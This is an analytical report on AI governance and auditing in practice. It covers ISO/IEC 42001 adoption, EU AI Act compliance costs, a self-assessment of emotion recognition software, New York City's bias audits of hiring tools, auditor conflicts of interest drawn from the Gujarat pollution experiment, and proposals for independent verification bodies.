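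3. **Owners.** It names a person responsible for each system. The head of recruitment is a better choice for the ranking tool than someone in IT, because the owner must be able to stop using it.
4. **Impact assessments.** The owner and an ethics adviser work out how the tool could harm applicants.
5. **Tests.** Engineers measure whether these harms occur, and how often.
6. **Internal audit.** Someone who does not run the tool checks whether people followed the first five steps. If the employer wants a certificate, the external audit comes after this.

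In practice, firms have to go back and forth between testing and impact assessment. For example, if a test shows that a tool ranks part-time nurses too low, the tool's owner has to reopen the assessment, which may not have mentioned those nurses.

### AstraZeneca and the question of what counts as AI

Even an inventory can be difficult in a large company, because someone has to decide what belongs in it. The most detailed early case is the drug company AstraZeneca, which adopted ethical principles for its use of data and AI in 2020. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit, which checks whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with moral principles. They observed and analysed the company's internal activities, focusing more on how the audit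 fitted into the organisation than on how particular models scored.

Earlier work on ethics-based auditing had focused on metrics and ways of displaying them, but the main difficulties at AstraZeneca were those of managing any large company. It had to decide what the audit should cover, get decentralised units to work to the same standards, explain the changes to staff and find a way to measure the results.

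The first of these difficulties depends partly on the definition of AI. If the employer in the hiring example counts only machine learning as AI, it would not review a hand-written rule that rejects everyone with a career break, although that rule could do as much harm as the ranking tool. Counting every automated rule would fill the employer's inventory with spreadsheets and leave the ethics adviser less time for the systems that matter. A definition based on a system's effect on people would work better, but the employer would then need to assess every system quickly to decide which ones to assess properly.

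Adopting a framework is harder for an organisation with separate units. A hospital group's recruitment office and its radiology department face different laws and have different data. If each writes its own rules, head office cannot compare the results. A single set written by head office may be too loose for radiology and irrelevant to recruitment. A workable compromise is for head office to set the questions, such as who could be harmed and who approved the risk, and let each unit choose its tests.

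Mökander and Floridi had unusually good access, but AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research. The study also covers only one company, before ISO/IEC 42001 existed. Because AstraZeneca had trouble measuring results, readers can learn a lot from the case about preparing for an audit but little about whether patients or staff were better off afterwards.

### What 23 European organisations expected to pay

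AstraZeneca is a multinational, and a small firm has far fewer people to spare for this work. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations about the standards planned for the EU AI Act. They ranged from 5 to 4,000 employees and included the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. Their cost estimates varied:

| Who gave the estimate | Expected cost |
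|---|---|
| AI providers | About €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time |
| A medical technology company | More than €200,000 for certification |
| Legal technology companies | €200,000–300,000 a year |

A cost of €100,000 comes to €5,000 per employee in a firm of 20 and €25 in a firm of 4,000. The larger firm would probably have more systems to assess and so pay more, but it is unlikely to pay 200 times as much.

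The standards documents themselves cost little by comparison. Kilian and colleagues assume a price of €100 to €300 each, so the roughly 35 planned standards would cost €3,500 to €10,500 in total. A firm can now ask the European Commission for free access to any that become part of EU law.

These are all forecasts of what it would cost to comply with unfinished standards. The firms had a reason to guess high, since they wanted more time and financial help. The researchers were not neutral either. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, where Ebel also works, and is on the board of the German AI Association. Jäck works for a policy institute linked to an investment firm. The estimates still indicate what small firms feared, but a study of actual spending would be much better evidence of the cost.

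### Time, thresholds and small firms

Most of the companies considered the August 2026 deadline impractical. They estimated that a firm needs about 12 months to comply with a single standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, even with outside help. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy website, gives a range of 6 to 12 months. Under the early 2025 timetable, firms would have had 6 to 8 months for all the standards together.

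Firms were also unsure what evidence would be good enough, especially for tests of bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which performance validation methods an assessor would accept. Others were unsure which systems the law's categories covered. A healthcare company knew that its imaging tools were medical devices, but adding a language model raised new questions. Transport companies discovered that nearly all their systems that respond to changing conditions, including ordinary route planning, might count as high-risk. A legal technology start-up faced a conflict between the Act's logging requirement and lawyers' duty of secrecy, which limits what a firm may record.

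Previous experience with regulation made a big difference. Healthcare companies that already followed medical device rules were more confident, and one found the change easier because it already had controls on its data. Education companies had no such routine to build on. Growing start-ups in several high-risk industries had begun preparing in mid-2023, while the youngest firms tended to put compliance off because they lacked staff and clear instructions. Few of the companies helped write the standards, and several said the discussions favoured large corporations.

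Kilian and colleagues recommend standards that set a performance level and let firms choose how to reach it. This would help the manufacturer, which could then test its product against a known level. But someone still has to choose that level, and the earlier objections to a single limit for all AI also apply here.

The timetable has eased since the interviews. The EU has postponed the duties for hiring tools to 2 December 2027, and the quality management standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect in October 2026. A vendor that started work on it then would have more than 13 months, which fits the firms' own estimate of the time needed for one standard. But the standards on bias, data and risk management are still unfinished. If the one on bias gained legal effect in June 2027, the vendor would have six months to implement it, about as little time as the firms complained of in 2025. EN 18286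 also leaves thresholds unclear, because it covers only a provider's procedures.

### An emotion recognition system under assessment

While they wait, firms can assess themselves against an existing catalogue. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS publishes one that works like a long questionnaire, with criteria under six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applied it to software that recognises emotions in faces.

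The software came from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. It classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. In an earlier attempt, the researchers had found faults they could not fix because nobody maintained the original program. This time they built a close copy, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They covered only reliability and fairness because they lacked time for other areas of medium risk.

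| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Results by sex, race and age | None | Available |

The accuracy of the first version looked tolerable for a choice among four emotions, where guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Technical tests then showed that the model hardly preferred its chosen answer to the other three. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities:

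entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each emotion. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386, so a value of 1.38 is close to the maximum. The accuracy figures in the documentation don't show this.

The researchers count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but that is only partly right, because neither version seems well calibrated. The first was right far more often than its confidence suggested. The improved version was right 68% of the time with a confidence of about 79%, so it seems overconfident. A catalogue that rewards higher confidence could push developers towards overconfident models unless it also includes a calibration test.

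The researchers also added a third collection of images and tested the two versions on different data, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from easier images.

The fairness results show how much an assessment depends on who sets the acceptable limit. The original images came with no information on sex, race or age, so the researchers used another program to estimate it. Mistakes in these labels can hide real gaps, as they can when applicants' sex is guessed from their names. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. It was nearly 70% for white people and about 62% for African-Americans, a gap of 7.85 percentage points that the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70 it was 45.61%, well below the 60% minimum for the system as a whole.

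The researchers could not find more pictures of people over 70, and decided the gap did not matter much because the installation is mainly for younger visitors. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness criteria. Their decision may be reasonable for an art exhibition, and they say the gap would have to be fixed before the system was used for other purposes. But a different assessor could have failed the system on the same numbers.

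Self-assessment also could not settle whether anyone should use the software at all. Since February 2025, the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, regardless of its accuracy, except for medical or safety reasons. Using the catalogue also does not give a presumption of conformity with the law. The developers benefited most clearly, because they found faults and fixed several of them. They also found that writing the documentation during development took little extra effort and produced a record of how the system actually behaved.

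### Where ethics staff and engineers hand work over

In the emotion recognition project, the same small team judged what was fair and ran the tests. In a larger firm, ethics staff and engineers have to pass work to each other at least three times.

The first handover happens when engineers turn an impact assessment into a test plan. An ethics adviser might write that the ranking tool could disadvantage carers. To test this, the engineers need to know who counts as a carer, which result to compare and how large a difference is too much. Without these details, they may test only what they can already measure, such as the difference between men and women. The interviews by Kilian and colleagues suggest that this handover is a weak point, since firms did not know what evidence on bias an assessor would want.

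The engineers may then have to report that they lack the data. Autischer and colleagues had no information on age or race at the start, and a vendor that never recorded applicants' caring duties would be in the same position. The engineers should take this problem back to the ethics adviser, who can propose asking applicants to volunteer the information or interviewing some of them. If the engineers leave the test out instead, the final report may not show that anyone was worried about carers.

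Finally, someone has to decide what to do about the results. If the engineers send only the average, the ethics adviser will not see the gap. If the adviser sees it but cannot delay the release, the system's owner may never have to answer the objection. The firm should therefore decide before the test who can stop a release and what result would make them do so.

Research on these handovers is older than most of the standards. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim, Chang and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 people at 17 companies. People in different jobs understood fairness differently and disagreed about how to evaluate it, so some of them spent time translating between colleagues, often without recognition. Where the company gave fairness work little money or credit,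 participants attached it to something colleagues already had to do, such as a privacy assessment or a set of performance measures. They worried that this could compromise the work. A privacy form, for example, has no obvious place to record a complaint that a ranking is unfair to carers.

The European interviews add little on this point because they cover the burden on each organisation, not how its staff divide the work. In a firm of five people, one person may do both jobs, which removes the misunderstandings but leaves nobody else to object.

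### Why do firms do it?

Firms have four main reasons to adopt a framework: customers demand it, the law requires or rewards it, it improves their reputation, or it makes their systems less likely to cause harm.

The effect of customers' demands is easiest to see with older standards. Companies in Italy need an ISO 9001 quality certificate to take part in public tenders, and Accredia attributes the concentration of certified sites in the construction industry to this rule. ISMS-AC lists meeting tender conditions as a benefit of information security certificates in Japan. ISO/IEC 42001 could spread the same way if public bodies began to ask for it, but there is little direct evidence so far that they do.

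Italy also shows how fast a certificate can spread when the state rewards it. A certification scheme for workplace gender equality grew from 823 certified sites in 2022 to 46,008 in 2025. Certified employers can pay lower social security contributions and get an advantage in public tenders. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates bring no comparable legal reward in the EU.

The law still influences firms that expect to need evidence later. The start-ups that began preparing in 2023 did so before the AI Act was final. Some companies outside the high-risk rules also planned to follow the standards because their customers might be covered, so the law influenced them indirectly.

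Reputation matters most to firms whose business depends on trust. KPMG Canada (2026) explained its certificate by saying that boards and regulators increasingly ask how firms govern AI, and that it could share its experience with clients facing the same questions. As an accountancy and consulting firm, it can earn money from that experience. Established healthcare and legal technology companies in the European interviews also hoped that regulation would increase trust in their market, while younger firms were more worried about falling behind American competitors.

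BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, from another accountancy firm, observes that certification is less common among organisations that use AI only internally. This is an impression rather than a count, but it fits the view that firms seek certification for commercial reasons. An employer's internal tool for choosing whom to dismiss could do more harm than a chatbot the employer sells, but no customer will ask to see a certificate for the internal tool. If firms sought certificates mainly to reduce harm, such tools would be among the first they covered.

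Evidence that adoption reduces harm is much weaker. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after firms adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Reputation and trust can rise without any change in a system's error rate. One of the studies dates from 2024, when the standard was at most about a year old, which left little time for lasting effects to appear.

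The emotion recognition study shows a concrete improvement, but the improvement came from testing and rebuilding a model, which a management system certificate does not require. Customers, expected laws and reputation therefore explain adoption of these frameworks better than any proven reduction in harm. Some managers surely care about harm as well, and a firm that wants a certificate for marketing may still discover a bad tool while doing its inventory. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to compare error rates and complaints at certified firms and similar uncertified firms, before and after certification.

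## How far can an AI audit be relied on?

Much of what researchers know about AI audits in practice comes from New York City. In July 2023 it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Employers must publish the results, so outsiders can read and check the audits.

### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains the requirements. At a minimum, the auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the impact ratios that compare these rates. The employer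 publishes these figures with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it.

Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. But either company can choose and pay the auditor. The agency does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

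The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. If an audit found an impact ratio of 0.50 for the ranking tool, the employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites for audits and notices, as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report what they found:

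| | Employers | Audits | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The researchers drew their sample mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. They also included employers they had found in an earlier search for audits, which may have raised the share.

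The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have used one that the law does not cover. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a tool's ranking 40% of the weight, experience 35% and references 25% needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool does not need one if it gives experience 40% and the ranking 35%. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

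An employer could also have sent its notice by email, or posted its audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one of the others said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

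The enforcing agency could have investigated further, but a review by the New York State Comptroller found its work ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the review, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

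The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's November law firm briefing, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, with algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities. A separate New York City Council measure, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

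### Who pays the auditor

An employer that pays for an audit can decide whether to publish an unfavorable result. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. They also thought that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, had impact ratios below 0.80. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80.

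The penalties help to explain this. The researchers calculate that an employer that breaks the law for a whole year faces a fine of up to $547,500. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio would help the plaintiff. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the fine.

The results look worse for employers in a later, larger collection. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of them. This is consistent with the earlier figure because a single audit contains many ratios. But the collection still covers only audits that someone chose to publish, and it includes only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

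Finance had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that AI companies should not choose their own evaluators. The government had officially designated the rating agencies, but that alone did not keep them honest.

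### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment changes what auditors report comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that the researchers ran with the state's regulator.

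About half of the plants, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their auditors as before. For the rest, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers took fresh readings at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' figures.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

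Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to take a correct reading, so better training would not have solved the problem. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment, the checks or the central fund would achieve without the others.

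AI audits involve the same conflict of interest, and part of the solution would work well for them too. A regulator can recalculate an impact ratio from the original records, much as an engineer can measure a chimney again. Suppose an auditor carries out 20 audits a year and falsifies five. If the regulator rechecks four of the 20 at random, and always recognises a false result, it has a 72% chance of catching at least one.

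Other parts would carry over less well. The engineers measured a physical quantity, but no measurement can settle whether it is fair to mark applicants down for a career break, and two honest auditors may disagree. Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it, so the plants had a reason to pollute less once the reports became accurate. New York sets no limit on the impact ratio. Paying auditors differently there would probably produce more honest audits, but employers would have less reason to change anything than the plants did.

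### What the auditor can see

Even an honest auditor may lack the information an audit needs. Most employers rent their hiring tools, so they and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. Public bodies can have the same difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

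The largest AI companies have also limited outside evaluators' access and time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report tensions since then over what the evaluators may publish.

Sometimes the information does not exist. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. The city does not let auditors guess these from names or other data, which avoids one source of error but leaves gaps. The researchers calculated how much the gaps could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

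s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the ranking tool selects 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 54/250 and the ratio 0.72. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.39. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, since it puts all the applicants with missing data in one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

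An employer with too few records can rely on invented test data. Auditors used test data in 16% of the audit reports, and in one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Such an audit does not show how the tool treats real people. Employers can also pool their records with other firms that use the same tool, so an audit on an employer's website may contain very little about its own hiring.

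### Vague criteria and unqualified auditors

New York's rules specify which ratios to calculate but leave many other choices to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor can examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. The auditor also decides how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

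Some auditors use this freedom to do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, describes criteria that also cover the company's governance and risk assessment. An employer that wants the cheapest audit can hire someone who only calculates the ratios. Both documents would be called bias audits, and a job applicant would have trouble telling them apart.

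Even the calculations in these audits can be wrong. The city defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. A competent reviewer would notice this within minutes, but nobody had to review the audit before the employer published it.

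No general qualification exists for people who evaluate AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for auditors of AI management systems, but someone who meets them may not have shown that they can test, for example, a hiring tool. Kalkar and colleagues add that only a small number of people can evaluate the most advanced models. Many of them know the developers socially and share their views about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things the developers do.

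### When the tool changes

An audit in New York is valid for a year, but the vendor in the example would update its ranking tool several times in that period. The published audits rarely make clear which version they cover. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024, they often could not tell whether a ratio differed because the tool had changed, the applicants had changed, or the auditor had selected the data differently. Some of the 2024 audits seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones.

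Many employers may not have renewed their audits. Of 25 audit reports from 2023, the researchers could find a follow-up report for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, so a missing audit does not prove a breach.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding apply only to a stated version, purpose, group of users and setting. This would make audits more accurate but less convenient. The employer that uses the ranking tool for nurses could no longer rely on an audit of how the tool ranks office staff.

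### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 focused on the people who carry out AI assurance. The government planned to bring together a group of interested organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for AI assurance and terms for access to information. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It expected the British assurance market to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell.

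These measures would help buyers recognise a competent auditor, and a common list of what auditors need to see would help them when a vendor refuses access. But no one has to follow a voluntary code. The client would also still choose and pay the auditor, and the Gujarat auditors misreported even though they had the necessary skills.

It is uncertain whether the roadmap still stands. The government website now labels it as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and the label does not show whether the new government has kept its predecessor's plans.

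### Independent verification organisations

American legislators have taken up the idea of an independent verification organisation, a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Several states passed laws on such bodies, or on AI auditors more generally, in 2026:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| California | Lets organisations apply for official designation, but requires no company to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. |
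| Connecticut | Sets up a pilot with up to five organisations. Companies they verify can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. |
| Illinois | Requires large developers of the most advanced models to have yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. |
| Virginia | Orders a study of whether such organisations would be useful. |

Only the Illinois law requires audits, and it does not cover vendors of hiring tools. Kalkar and colleagues object to this focus on the largest developers and the worst disasters, because far more people encounter AI when they apply for a job or a benefit.

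Their own design resembles the Gujarat system. Companies would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and an independent administrator would choose the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise, but could not pick its own. The evaluator would write down its questions, methods and required evidence before the test, and would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings. A separate authority would settle disputes over access. If the company still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by withholding information.

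The design directly addresses payment and access, but it needs several institutions that do not exist, and a legislature would have to impose the fee. Small vendors might struggle to pay it, though the proposal includes a sliding scale. The administrator would have great power over the market, and evaluators might learn to please the administrator instead of the client. Kalkar and her co-authors belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could gain work from such a law. Still, their central idea has better experimental support, from Gujarat, than any of the alternatives, provided that someone also rechecks the evaluators' work.

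### Testing the auditors

Forensic laboratories check their analysts with proficiency tests, in which the organiser already knows the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluators. Where possible, the organiser would mix the test cases into ordinary work, so that evaluators could not make a special effort for them. ISO/IEC 17043 already sets requirements for organisations that run such tests.

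To test auditors of hiring tools, an organiser could send ten of them the same 400 application records, with a known impact ratio of 0.74, a few duplicate applicants and 50 people of unknown sex. The organiser could then easily see which auditors found the right ratio, removed the duplicates and warned about the missing data. A test like this could have exposed many of the mistakes in the New York audits.

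Judgement is harder to test, because the organiser could include a questionable rule about career breaks and see who noticed it, but could not mark one view of its fairness as correct. Evaluators can also apply a poor method perfectly, so Kalkar and colleagues want separate studies of whether each method measures what it is supposed to. A proficiency test also measures auditors' ability rather than how they behave when a client is paying them, which the Gujarat experiment measured.

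### Checking audits against later failures

A regulator could also keep a record of what happens to systems after they pass an audit. If systems approved by one auditor kept failing, buyers would have a reason to avoid that auditor, and researchers could learn which audit methods miss which faults. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after release and to use reports of incidents and complaints.

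Comparing auditors by how many of their approved tools later fail requires a large number of tools. Suppose two auditors each approve 50 tools, and three of the first auditor's tools later fail, compared with six of the second's. If both auditors were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about half the time. The second auditor may also have audited riskier tools, such as those used in hospitals. Ranking auditors by failures alone would discourage them from auditing such tools.

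The other difficulty is that many failures go unnoticed. A hospital knows when a surgical robot injures a patient, but a nurse whom the ranking tool wrongly placed 300th gets the same email as every other rejected applicant, so she has no sign of an error to report. In New York, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, which she may not know. For hiring tools, a regulator would therefore have to look for failures itself, for example by asking experienced recruiters to review a random sample of rejected applications and comparing their judgements with the audit.
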